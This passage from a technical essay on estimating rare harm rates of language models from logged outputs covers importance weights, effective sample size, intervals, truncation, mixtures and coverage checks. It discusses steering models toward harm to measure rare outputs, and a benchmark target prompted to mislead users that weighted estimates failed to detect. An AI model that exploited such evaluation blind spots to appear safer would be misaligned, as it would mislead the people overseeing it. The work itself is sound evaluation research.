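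The comparison leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harm. In 10,000 samples per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful response to only 27% of requests and Olmo-3-7B to 18%, so the comparison covers about 85 requests for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving out the zeros also biases the direct estimates upward. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including a harmful response, and when they do, the direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000. A weighted estimate that was exactly right would then appear at least ten times too low.

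The benchmark is noisy at higher rates too. A direct estimate of 0.1% based on ten harmful responses has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Agreement with it shows that a weighted estimate is about the right size, but cannot show that the estimate is accurate to within a few percent.

Direct sampling is not a practical check on the lowest estimates. For one request, the estimated harm rate of Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², so finding one harmful response would take about 200 billion samples on average. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the logging model's harmful responses use wording that Phi-4 almost never produces, while the harmful responses Phi-4 would produce are missing from the sample. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which no number of direct samples could confirm.

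The high estimates are better supported. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues found the rewording with the highest estimated harm rate and drew 100 direct samples for it. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also chose one logging model for each target, using 10% of the requests, and applied it to all the requests. A logging model that works well on average may work badly for some requests, and an average error over all requests can hide this. Computing the harmful ESS for each request would help reveal such cases, and it needs only the weights and verdicts the researchers already had. A value below about 10 would mean a standard error of more than 30% of the estimate. The harmful ESS would also show whether the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² came from one response or from hundreds,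 though it would not settle whether that estimate is correct.

### The case for reporting intervals

Because the ESS ignores how much the outcome varies, Dutta and colleagues argue that evaluators should report confidence intervals. The 50-response example supports their argument. Suppose the response with a weight of 200 is harmless and one with a weight of 0.98 is harmful instead. The weights don't change, so the ESS is still 2,016, but the standard error falls from 1.95 percentage points to 0.07.

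Their other reason is that many off-policy methods do not reweight outcomes in this way. For example, a direct method fits a model that predicts the outcome and averages its predictions for the target policy. The ESS of the importance weights does not show how large the error in those predictions is. Evaluators can in principle calculate an interval for any method, and its width means the same thing for all of them. Dutta and colleagues therefore propose reporting interval widths and using simulations with a known answer to test how often the intervals contain it. This frequency is usually called the interval's coverage. Coverage in this sense is unrelated to whether the logging model covers the target's behaviour.

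But intervals can also be unreliable when a few outputs dominate the estimate. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the 50-response log and for the same log with the heavily weighted response replaced by an ordinary harmless one.

| Method | With the heavy response | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ESS in the usual formula | 1.8% to 3.2% | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Normal, from the outcome-specific standard error | −1.3% to 6.3% | 0.4% to 0.6% |
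| Bootstrap | 0.4% to 6.3% | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Hoeffding, with weights of at most 200 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Suppose A produces a response like the heavy one an average of once in 10,000 responses, always with a weight of 200, so that B's true harm rate is 2.49%. About 37% of logs then contain no such response. In those logs, three of the four methods give a narrow interval far below the true rate. The normal and bootstrap intervals therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time, instead of 95%.

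The narrowest intervals are thus the wrong ones, and an evaluator who compared methods or logs by interval width would prefer them. The average weight in such a log would be about 0.98, and the mean-weight test would detect this shortfall from 1 only if the other weights varied little.

### Why each kind of interval fails or widens

A normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which for a self-normalized estimate requires both the weights and the products of weight and outcome to have finite variance. If the tail has a k between 0.5 and 1, the errors follow a skewed distribution, so most logs give an estimate that is somewhat too low and a few give one that is far too high. Even with finite variance, the normal approximation needs many contributions of similar size, and the negative lower limit in the table is a sign that this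 log has too few.

Vehtari and colleagues used the outcome-specific k-hat on an industrial dataset with 21 observations, and the standard errors were again too small when k-hat was above 0.7.

To compute a bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws 10,000 responses from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The heavy response is absent from about 37% of the resampled logs, appears once in another 37%, and twice in 18%. The interval is therefore skewed, as it should be, and its lower limit isn't negative. But resampling cannot add a kind of response that the original log lacks.

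Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that the bootstrap gives correct intervals when there is enough data and the logs sufficiently cover the target policy's behaviour. They add that these conditions often do not hold in practice. They studied estimates from fitted models rather than importance weights, but the example above fails for the same reason. When a log has several responses to each prompt, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, because resampling single responses would treat responses to the same prompt as independent.

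Even when the log contains the heavy response, the normal and bootstrap intervals both have an upper limit of 6.3%, which is too low. For a single observed event, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of events is 0.025 to 5.57. Each event here adds two percentage points to the estimated harm rate, so with the other 49 harmful responses held fixed, the interval for the harm rate is about 0.5% to 11.6%. This correction is rough because it assumes that every response of the heavy kind has a weight of 200, but it better reflects the uncertainty that comes from relying on one response.

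Concentration inequalities avoid these assumptions. If the product of weight and outcome always lies in a range of width b, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the ordinary estimate is within

b · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate. With 10,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, this is 1.4 percentage points for plain sampling, where b is 1. With weights of up to 200 it is 272 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 740 million outputs. Moreover, b must be the largest weight that any harmful output could have, not the largest one in the log. For two language models and a long response, that limit may be astronomically large or unknown.

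More refined bounds can still be too wide to use. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) tested bounds on eight classification datasets of 1,484 to 28,056 examples, with outcomes between 0 and 1. For one kind of trained target policy, the concentration term in its bound for the self-normalized estimate ranged from 0.71 to 3.06. The term exceeded 1 on four of the eight datasets, which is enough to make the bound useless. For an ideal target policy, the term ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, which is still large compared with any harm rate an evaluator would want to measure.

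This is why evaluators often accept a weaker guarantee. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and that researchers use normal approximations instead. That is reasonable when the harmful ESS is in the hundreds. When it is 1.55, the width of the Hoeffding interval more accurately reflects what we can guarantee from the log.

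Selecting the target model after seeing the estimates can also bias the result. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all the interval methods it reviews assume a target policy known in advance. If an evaluator compares ten candidate models on the same log and reports the interval for the one with the lowest estimated harm rate, that estimate is probably too low, partly because the selection favours models whose harmful responses happen to be missing from the log. Re-estimating the chosen model's harm rate on a second log from A, set aside for this purpose, removes this bias.

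The best test of an interval method is the simulation that Dutta and colleagues recommend. For a language model, the evaluator could pick a harm common enough to measure directly, estimate B's rate from a large fresh sample, draw many logs from A, and compute a 95% interval from each. About 95% of those intervals should contain B's rate. This takes far more sampling than a single estimate, and good results for a common harm don't guarantee good results for a rare one. But poor results would be a strong reason not to use the method for either.

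### What zero observed harm shows

If 10,000 direct samples from a model contain no harm, then with 95% confidence the model's harm rate on those prompts is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The same result in A's log gives this limit only for A. To get a limit for B, the evaluator must multiply A's limit by the largest weight a harmful response could have. If that weight is 200, B's harm rate could be as high as 6%. If nobody knows the largest weight, the log gives no useful upper limit for B.

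None of the outcome-specific checks work when the log contains no harmful responses. The harmful ESS is zero divided by zero, there are no harmful weights to fit, and leaving out any response does not change the estimate. The normal and bootstrap intervals both run from 0% to 0%. An evaluator should report "no harmful responses in the log", with the number of responses, rather than an estimated harm rate of zero.

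A harm rate estimate of zero is even harder to interpret when the responses come from a purpose-built logging model. The target may almost never be harmful on that prompt, or the logging model may have failed to produce the harmful responses that the target would give. Before interpreting the zero, the evaluator needs to confirm that the logging model produces harmful outputs on similar prompts.

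Wu and Hilton (2024) met this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next token. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the inputs were random, and the importance weights applied to inputs instead of responses. They tested three models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input. To get true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero.

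Wu and Hilton point out that a zero of this kind cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their two importance-sampling methods did better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and all four beat plain sampling. But many of the estimates were still exactly zero. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Under this score, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, while an estimate of zero has no finite score. This suits safety evaluation, where underestimating a harm is usually the worse mistake. The paper deals with the zeros by adjusting all the estimates with a formula that adds a small constant, fitted to tokens whose true probabilities were known. An evaluator with an unknown harm rate usually has no known probabilities to fit the formula to, and so cannot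 tell from the log how far above zero the estimate should be.

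## Harmful behaviour that the logged data does not contain

A log can contain dozens of harmful outputs and still lack an important kind of harmful behaviour. Suppose that A and B both give an ordinary kind of harmful response 0.5% of the time. B also gives a second kind, perhaps learned in fine-tuning, 0.2% of the time, while A gives it once in a million responses. B's harm rate is therefore 0.7%. Responses of the second kind have a weight of 2,000, but 99% of logs with 10,000 responses from A contain none.

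### A log that passes every check

Suppose that the other weights have a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and are roughly log-normal. A typical log then gives these results:

| Check | Typical result |
|---|---|
| ESS fraction | 80% |
| k-hat | close to 0 |
| Average weight | 0.998, with a standard error of 0.005 |
| Harmful ESS | about 40, from 50 harmful responses |
| Estimated harm rate | 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.35% to 0.65% |

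Every check passes. The average weight is 0.002 too low, but this is only 0.4 standard errors. The estimate omits the second kind of harm, and its interval excludes the true rate of 0.7%.

About one log in 100 contains an example of the harmful behaviour. That response adds 20 percentage points to the ordinary estimate and cuts the ESS to about 36. The estimate is still unbiased, but its true standard error is two percentage points, while the standard error computed from a typical log is about 0.08 percentage points.

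### Why the observed weights cannot rule it out

Suppose the second kind of response were harmless, such as an odd joke. B's harm rate would then be 0.5% instead of 0.7%. But B's probabilities would be the same, so every response in a typical log would have the same weight and the same verdict as before. No statistic computed from that log could therefore distinguish the two cases.

The average weight can at least put an upper limit on how much is missing. If it is 0.998 with a standard error of 0.005, up to about 1.2% of B's probability, six times the true figure, could lie on responses that the log lacks. With 250,000 logged responses, the shortfall of 0.002 would reach two standard errors, even though 78% of such logs would still contain no example. But detecting it would require extremely accurate weights. A consistent error of four millionths in each token's log-probability can raise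 the weight of a 500-token response by 0.2%, which would hide the shortfall. Even a clear shortfall would show only that some responses are missing, and they might be harmless.

Pooling logs from several models helps only if at least one of the models showed the missing behaviour. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* introduces a check for pooled samples, the effective number of proposals. It combines the total weight on each logging model's outputs with a measure of how similar those outputs are, so five near-copies of one model count as little more than one model. It detects redundancy that the ESS misses, but like the ESS it uses only the logged outputs, so it cannot detect a behaviour that none of the models showed.

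### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested importance weights on real text and got poor estimates with a high ESS, though not for the reason in the example above. They took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and dropped 39 for which they lacked usable log-probabilities. The logging model was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. They compared it with four targets:

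- an identical copy, run with a different random seed
- the same model with a prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improves the user's life
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with a prompt telling it to confuse and mislead the user.

The researchers measured the quality of responses rather than harm. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and had a much cheaper model score every response. They then calibrated the cheaper model's scores against a sample of GPT-5's, and smoothed the importance weights to make them more even.

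| Target | Raw ESS fraction | Raw tail index | k implied by the index | Smoothed ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 1.08 | 0.9 | 99.0% |
| Parallel-universe prompt | 0.6% | 0.56 | 1.8 | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 82.1% |
| Misleading prompt | 0.4% | 0.13 | 7.7 | 84.6% |

After smoothing, every tail index was above 10 (k below 0.1). But as noted earlier, the smoothed estimates had a near-chance ranking accuracy of 47%, compared with 94% for calibrated scores on fresh outputs. Both figures are averages over many sample sizes, label budgets and repetitions.

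Five systems make ten pairs, and four of those pairs include the model prompted to mislead its users. A method that always ranked this model last and guessed the other six pairs would score 70% on average. The smoothed estimates scored 47%, so they often failed to identify this model.

### How smoothing removed the warning

The raw weights for the three changed systems were extremely concentrated. Their ESS was equivalent to between 20 and 35 outputs out of 4,961, and their tail indices implied an infinite mean. Landesberg and Narayan nevertheless conclude that weighting failed despite a healthy ESS, because of poor coverage rather than concentrated weights. Under the paper's default rules, the ESS fraction must be at least 30% and the tail index at least 2, and no conclusions may be drawn from logged data when the index is below 1. The raw weights of all three changed systems fail these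 rules, and even the identical copy misses the first two thresholds.

The smoothing replaces each weight with a function of the response's judge score. It fits one function that rises with the score and one that falls, and can add a third option in which every weight is 1. It then picks the mixture for which weight times score varies least, without penalizing bias. By default, a last step caps the variance of the smoothed weights at 1. Weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of at most 1 always have an ESS fraction of at least 50%, so under that default the smoothed weights can't fail the 30% rule, however bad the original weights were.

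The smoothed function is unreliable when a few outputs dominate the raw weights, because those outputs also dominate the average weight at each judge score. The idea behind smoothing is reasonable, since only these averages would matter if the judge score captured everything relevant to the outcome. Each average is the rate at which B receives the score divided by the rate at which A does.

A high ESS also limits how much the weights can change an estimate. If the ESS fraction is f, the weighted average of the scores differs from the unweighted average by at most √(1/f − 1) standard deviations of the scores. For the misleading prompt, f was 84.6%, so the limit is 0.43 standard deviations. The systems other than this model averaged about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores with that average have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. Weighting could therefore lower the estimate by at most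 0.19, to about 0.56. Weights this even could not have brought the estimate down to the true value of about 0.48.

Another measure leaves out the misleading prompt. By that measure, smoothing reduced the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, about the same as with fresh outputs. But the remaining systems had similar scores, so an evaluator who ignored the weights and reported the logging model's own average would also have done well.

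### The coverage measure and its 0.70 gate

Landesberg and Narayan measure coverage using a region T of responses that are typical of the target. They compute the average negative log-probability per token for each of the target's own responses and take the 90th percentile as a cut-off. T includes every response at or below this cut-off, so it contains 90% of the target's responses. Their measure, target-typicality coverage, is the share of the logging model's responses that fall in T. They advise against relying on logged data when this share is below 0.70.

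The identical copy should have had a coverage of 90% but had 79.6%, so the measure was off by about ten percentage points in the one case with a known answer. The evidence for a coverage cut-off of exactly 70% is also weak. Landesberg and Narayan chose it for logs of about 5,000 responses and differences of about 0.02 between systems, and no system in the benchmark had a coverage between 50% and 79%. The measure also uses the same cut-off on every prompt to decide whether a response is typical of B. On an easy prompt, where most tokens are predictable, a response from A can count as typical of B even if B would almost never write it.

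The measure cannot detect rare harms. In the example at the start of this section, A and B behave alike except in 0.2% of B's responses, so coverage is about 90% and the log passes. T also excludes the 10% of B's responses with the least predictable wording, which could include all of the second kind of harm.

The paper's other overlap check compares the distributions of judge scores for the two models. It adds up √(A's share × B's share) over the possible scores and requires a total of at least 0.85. In the example, the total would be at least 0.999. A log can pass even if up to 28% of B's responses get scores that A's responses never get.

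### How much of the loss comes from coverage

Landesberg and Narayan use the following lower bound to explain the failure. Write A(T) and B(T) for the two models' probabilities of producing a response in T. Then

standard error ≥ (σ / √n) · (B(T) / √A(T)) · √(1 + χ²)

Here σ² is the smallest outcome variance for any fixed response in T, and χ² measures how differently A and B distribute their probability within T. The factor B(T)/√A(T) is the penalty for poor coverage, and √(1 + χ²) is the penalty for mismatch inside the covered region. The paper reports their product for each system. Since B(T) is 0.9 and A(T) is the measured coverage, the two factors are easy to separate.

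| Target | Coverage | Reported product | Coverage penalty | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universe prompt | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Misleading prompt | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Poor coverage at most doubles the standard error, while mismatch inside the region multiplies it by 12 to 47. A log about four times as large would offset the worst coverage penalty, but offsetting the smallest of the three mismatch penalties would take a log about 130 times as large. At the 0.70 gate, the coverage penalty is only 1.08. Of the three changed systems, the one with the best coverage also has the largest total loss.

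The reported products are doubtful. The average squared weight inside T cannot exceed the average over all outputs, so the product should be at most √(n/ESS). From the raw ESS fractions, this limit is between 12 and 16 for the changed systems, but the reported products are two to five times larger, and the paper does not explain how they were calculated. If the limits are used instead, the mismatch penalties fall to between 6 and 10, still far more than the coverage penalties. Mismatch inside T means that the weights there are uneven, which the raw ESS had already shown.

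Landesberg and Narayan are right about coverage in a broader sense. A's responses may fall in T but differ from the ones B would give, and mismatch is then a lack of coverage on a finer scale. In their simulation with exact weights, coverage fell from above 80% to below 1% for medium and large differences between the models as sequences grew from 25 to 400 tokens. The error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error with fresh samples stayed near 0.01. Weighting can therefore fail on long text even without scoring errors. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of concentration, because longer sequences also make the weights more uneven.

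In the benchmark, errors in the log-probabilities add to the problem, and Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. They argue that if these errors were the only problem, smoothing should have improved the rankings more. That argument is weak because smoothing evens out wrong weights without correcting them.

The bound has two further limits for an evaluator of harm. If the verdict depends only on the text of the response, as in the running example, σ is zero and the bound allows a standard error of zero. The proof also uses the original weights, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the same limit applies after smoothing. A calculation from the proof is more useful here. If every response in a region T is harmful, that region's contribution to the ordinary estimate has a standard error of about

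(B(T) / √(n · A(T))) · √(1 + χ²)

For the second kind of harm, B(T) is 0.002 and A(T) is one in a million. With equal weights inside the region, this gives the two percentage points mentioned earlier. But the evaluator needs to know about the behaviour to define the region, and A's log contains no sign of it.

### Checking with samples from the target model

The coverage measure already needs B's own responses to set its cut-off. An evaluator who can get such responses can use them to look for missing behaviour directly. The second kind of harm is 2,000 times as common in B's output as in A's, so about 1,500 responses from B have a 95% chance of including it, while a log from A would need about three million. The check has four steps:

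1. Sample responses from B on the same prompts, with B's deployment settings.
2. Score each response under both models and compute its weight, B(y)/A(y).
3. Flag every response whose weight is above n times the smallest harm rate that matters, where n is the size of A's log.
4. Have the judge mark the flagged responses, and search A's log for anything similar to the harmful ones.

The weight is a better measure than A's probability alone, because every long response is improbable under any model. The threshold in step 3 is the same as in the earlier check on known examples of B's harmful behaviour. With 10,000 logged responses and a harm rate of 0.2%, the threshold is 20.

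If the sample contains the second kind of harm, the check will very probably flag it. The ratio A(y)/B(y) averages at most 1/2,000 over B's responses of that kind. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of them can have a ratio above 1/100, so at least 95% have a weight of 100 or more, whereas the largest weight in a typical log from A would be about 5. A flagged response will sometimes have an infinite weight because A's top-p sampling excludes one of its tokens.

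What to do with the flagged responses depends on how many there are. If the check flags only a few, someone should read them all. If it flags a large share, the log is too small for this target or too different from it, and there is little point in reading the responses one by one. In the earlier log-normal examples, where the log-probabilities differ by 0.1 per token, the check would flag about 0.6% of B's responses at 100 tokens, 31% at 400 tokens and 74% at 1,000 tokens.

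A high weight on a harmful response does not prove that A lacks the behaviour, because A may produce the same harm in different words. Step 4 therefore includes a search of the log. Scoring errors can also create very large weights on long responses, so the evaluator should run the identity test first.

### How large the sample must be

If B shows a behaviour in a fraction r of its responses, the chance that m independent samples include at least one example is 1 − (1 − r)^m. For a 95% chance, m must be about 3/r.

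| Rate in B's responses | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance | Chance with 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | above 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 87% |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 expert labels for each target system, to test whether the cheap judge is still accurate on average. That may be enough to detect a shift in average quality, but a harm that occurs in 0.2% of responses would probably not appear in a sample of 200.

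The samples should cover as many different prompts as possible. Suppose that B always shows the behaviour on 20 of the 10,000 prompts and never on the others. Sampling one response to each of 1,500 randomly chosen prompts has about a 4% chance of missing all 20. Sampling five responses to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts gives the same number of responses but has about a 54% chance of missing them.

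If none of 1,500 responses is both flagged and harmful, then with 95% confidence such responses make up less than 0.2% of B's output on these prompts. The evaluator can report this limit as a separate allowance for harm that may be missing from the log. A much lower limit would require a much larger sample, so this check is of little use for harms that occur about once in a million responses.

The number of samples worth judging depends on the cost of a verdict. In the benchmark, 25,000 GPT-5 verdicts cost $55, so 1,500 would cost about $3. At that price, it makes sense to judge every sample, which also gives a direct estimate of B's harm rate. If the judge is a physician or a security specialist, whose verdicts cost more, the evaluator can ask them to judge only the flagged responses and still find out whether the log lacks an important kind of harm.

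## Choosing between repair, fresh sampling and no estimate

Most remedies for a bad weighted estimate fix only one kind of fault, so the right remedy depends on which check failed. An evaluator who can run B and pay for the verdicts should usually sample from B instead of repairing the weights. For everyone else, the table lists the checks in the order to run them. It starts with the weights because wrong weights make every later result meaningless. Coverage is last, but it needs checking even when everything else passes.

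| Failed check | What can help | What cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity test, or an average weight far above 1 | Rescoring with the right token ids, settings and model versions | More outputs, capping, smoothing |
| Low overall ESS | More outputs from A, or a logging model closer to B | Capping the weights until the ESS passes |
| High k-hat | Pareto smoothing up to about 0.7, or a logging model closer to B | A slightly larger log |
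| Low harmful ESS | More harmful outputs, or a doubly robust estimate with an accurate cheap judge | Self-normalization |
| B's own samples show harm that A's log lacks | Adding judged outputs from B | Any reweighting of A's log alone |

A low overall effective sample size (ESS) needs no remedy if the logging model was built to be harmful, the estimate is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate, and the ESS for the harmful samples is high.

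### Truncation and its bias

Truncation lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. Vehtari and colleagues describe a common rule, due to Ionides, that sets the cap at √n times the average weight. For 10,000 outputs with an average weight of 1, the cap is 100. In the earlier log, where one of 50 harmful responses has a weight of 200, this cap lowers the ordinary estimate from 2.49% to 1.49%, and tighter caps lower it further.

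| Cap | Estimated harm rate | Standard error (percentage points) | ESS fraction | Harmful ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 2.00 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.49% | 1.00 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.59% | 0.12 | 99% | 23 |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.07 | 100% | 49 |

If A produces the heavy kind of response once in 10,000 times, B's true harm rate is 2.49%. Each tighter cap on the weights then improves every diagnostic but makes the estimate worse. With a cap of 10, the normal 95% interval runs from 0.35% to 0.83%, far below the true rate. The ESS and k-hat have to come from the raw weights because, after capping, they mostly reflect the choice of cap.

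Truncation can never raise an ordinary harm estimate. For a cap c, min(wᵢ, c) is at most wᵢ, and the verdict hᵢ is 0 or 1, so min(wᵢ, c) · hᵢ is at most wᵢhᵢ. Adding up the outputs and dividing by n gives

Σ min(wᵢ, c) · hᵢ / n ≤ Σ wᵢhᵢ / n

The two sides are equal only if no harmful output has a weight above the cap. *Double Clipping* (2023) derives the average size of the error. For a harm verdict it is

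bias = −E_B[h · (1 − c/w)], counting only outputs with w > c

In the example, 2% of B's responses are harmful and have a weight of 200. A cap of 100 halves that weight, so the bias is −1 percentage point. A larger log does not reduce this bias if the cap stays fixed. Under the √n rule, the cap grows with the size of the log. With 40,000 outputs it would reach 200 and no longer affect these responses.

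A downward bias is cautious when the estimate is a reward, but not when it is a harm rate. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) treats such reductions as pessimistic adjustments, which are useful for choosing a policy by its estimated reward because they make an untested policy look worse. The same reduction in an estimated harm rate makes the untested model look safer.

The proof doesn't cover the self-normalized estimate, because truncation also shrinks its denominator. In the earlier variant of the log, which adds a harmless response with weight 2,000, capping weights at 200 would raise the self-normalized estimate from 2.07% to 2.44%.

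*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* calls choosing the cap a hard problem without good practical solutions, and notes that setting it from the observed weights doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. An evaluator who tries several caps could report anything from 0.51% to 2.49% for the same log, so it is best to fix the rule for choosing the cap before seeing the verdicts.

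Truncation also does nothing about weights that are moderately uneven. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that a cap of 50 changed nothing when the logging rule's minimum probability already limited the weights to 50. When the possible weights were larger, capping reduced the median error of the weighted estimate from 0.111 to 0.090, while a doubly robust estimate had an error of about 0.04 either way.

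### An upper limit from the missing weight

A truncated estimate is more useful with an upper limit beside it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the search engine Bing, shows how to get one. It sets every weight above a limit R to zero, which gives an estimate that is too low on average. Because the outcome is at most 1, the discarded region can add no more than the weight that is now missing from the average. Writing w̄ for the remaining weights, and leaving out sampling error,

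Σ w̄ᵢhᵢ / n ≤ harm rate ≤ Σ w̄ᵢhᵢ / n + (1 − Σ w̄ᵢ / n)

For the 50-response log with R = 100, the lower limit is 0.49%. The remaining weights average 0.98, so the upper limit is 2.49%. A log with no heavy response would give almost the same limits, because its average weight would also be about 0.98.

The method also gives a better interval for the earlier log that passed every check but lacked a harm found in 0.2% of B's responses. The ordinary interval for that log, 0.35% to 0.65%, missed the true rate of 0.7%. Adding the missing weight of 0.2% and its sampling error raises the upper limit to about 1.7%, so the interval now includes the true rate. But the sampling error alone adds about one percentage point, so with 10,000 outputs the limit is of little use for harms much rarer than 1%. Like the mean-weight test, the method needs correct, unnormalized weights.

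The Bing study uses the two sources of width to decide whether to collect more data or change the logging system. A larger log will help if most of the width comes from sampling error, but if most of it comes from missing weight, more data of the same kind won't help much and the logging system has to change. The researchers tested the method by randomly varying a threshold for showing ads and using that data to predict the effect of lowering it by about 18%. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of page views that used the lower threshold over the same period. However, this test changed only one number, while a new language model can change every token.

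### Smoothing the largest weights

Pareto smoothing keeps more of the large weights than truncation does, because it spreads them along a fitted tail instead of cutting them all to the same value. It assumes that the largest weights continue the pattern of the others in the tail. In 2017 tests by Vehtari and colleagues, raw, truncated and smoothed weights all worked well when k-hat was below a third. As k approached 0.5, the error of the raw estimate rose well above the errors of the other two. Between 0.5 and the usual limit of 0.7, the bias from truncation grew faster than the bias from smoothing.

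One isolated heavy response breaks the assumption. If the fit to the 50-response log gives a threshold of 1, a scale of 0.05 and a k-hat of 0.4, smoothing replaces the weight of 200 with about 2.5, and the estimated harm rate falls to about 0.5%. This is worse than capping at 100, and the k-hat of 0.4 doesn't indicate a problem. Anyone who smooths the weights should therefore also report the unsmoothed estimate and check any harmful response whose weight changes a lot.

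### Mixing the target into the logging model

If the evaluator can collect new outputs, a safer remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction α of the responses from B itself. The weight becomes

w(y) = B(y) / (α · B(y) + (1 − α) · A(y))

The denominator is at least α · B(y), so no weight can exceed 1/α. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the resulting limit on the variance of a single weighted outcome:

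variance ≤ (σ² + (1 − α)μ²) / α

Here σ² is the variance of a verdict on one of B's outputs, and μ is B's harm rate. So for a rare harm, 10,000 outputs with α = 0.1 estimate the harm rate at least about as precisely as 1,000 outputs from B would.

An existing log can also become part of a mixture. Adding 1,500 judged responses from B, on the same prompts, to the log that lacked the 0.2% harm makes B's share 13%, so no weight can exceed 7.7. The missing kind of harm, which had a weight of 2,000 in A's log, should appear about three times in the combined data. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the 1,500 new responses alone. Reaching 0.13 with B alone would take about 3,900 responses. He and Owen show that fixing the number of outputs from each model, as here, is never worse than choosing the model at random for each output.

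Mixing makes the estimate less precise when the logging model is already very good. If 10% of the outputs come from B instead of the ideal harmful logging model, most of that 10% contribute nothing, and an estimate that had no variance becomes noisy. He and Owen's remedy is to subtract correction terms, called control variates, whose averages are known because each model's probabilities must sum to 1. With the best coefficients, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one that uses only the outputs from the best model in the mixture.

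*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to logging distributions learned from data, though for continuous variables rather than text. The mixture estimate stays unbiased. The error bound is tightest at an intermediate share for the safe component, because one term grows as that share shrinks and another as it increases.

Angell and colleagues also mix the target into their harmful model, but they average the two models' probabilities at every token. This limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but the weight of a T-token response can reach (1/α)^T. With α = 0.5 and 200 tokens, that is about 10⁶⁰. To limit the whole response's weight to 1/α, the evaluator has to choose one model for each response and sample every token from it.

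### Intermediate models and shorter weights

Another way to make the weights more even is to log outputs from a model between A and B. In the earlier log-normal example with 1,000-token responses, the expected ESS fraction was 0.005%. Halving the typical difference per token raises it to 8%. But this approach can't repair an old log, because it requires new outputs and new verdicts. It is mainly useful when B's harmful outputs are too rare to measure by sampling from B directly.

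Angell and colleagues use intermediate models for that purpose. They vary how strongly they steer the model towards harm, and can switch back to the unaltered target after a set number of tokens. After the switch, both models have the same probabilities, so only the tokens before it affect the weight. Stronger steering produces more harm but makes the weights less even. They choose the settings by searching on a sample of requests, and the chosen settings had the lowest error for every target they tested. Switching early can fail if the target goes back to refusing, or if the harm depends on unlikely choices later in the response.

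Per-step weights multiply fewer ratios without changing the logging model. If a conversation becomes harmful at turn 3 and nothing later can reverse that verdict, its weight needs only the ratios up to turn 3. The later ratios average 1, so dropping them reduces noise without adding bias. This doesn't help when the judge needs the whole conversation. Using only the turn 3 ratio would instead estimate what B would do at that turn after A had handled the first two.

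Capping each step's ratio is not a substitute, because the product of the capped ratios can still be very large. Ten ratios of 20, for example, multiply to about 10¹³. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) capped the ratio for each treatment decision at 20. For an unmodified language model, the cap affected 89% of the decisions, yet the ESS over 500 patients was only 2.1, and one patient had 63% of the total weight.

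The weight can sometimes be based on only the part of the output that affects the outcome. In the Bing study, users saw the ads but not the scores that selected them, so the researchers replaced the ratio of score probabilities with the ratio of probabilities for the displayed set of ads, which made the intervals much narrower. For a language model whose harm depends only on a tool call, the equivalent ratio uses the probability of that call, summed over all the reasoning that could precede it. That sum is usually infeasible to compute unless the reasoning is very short.

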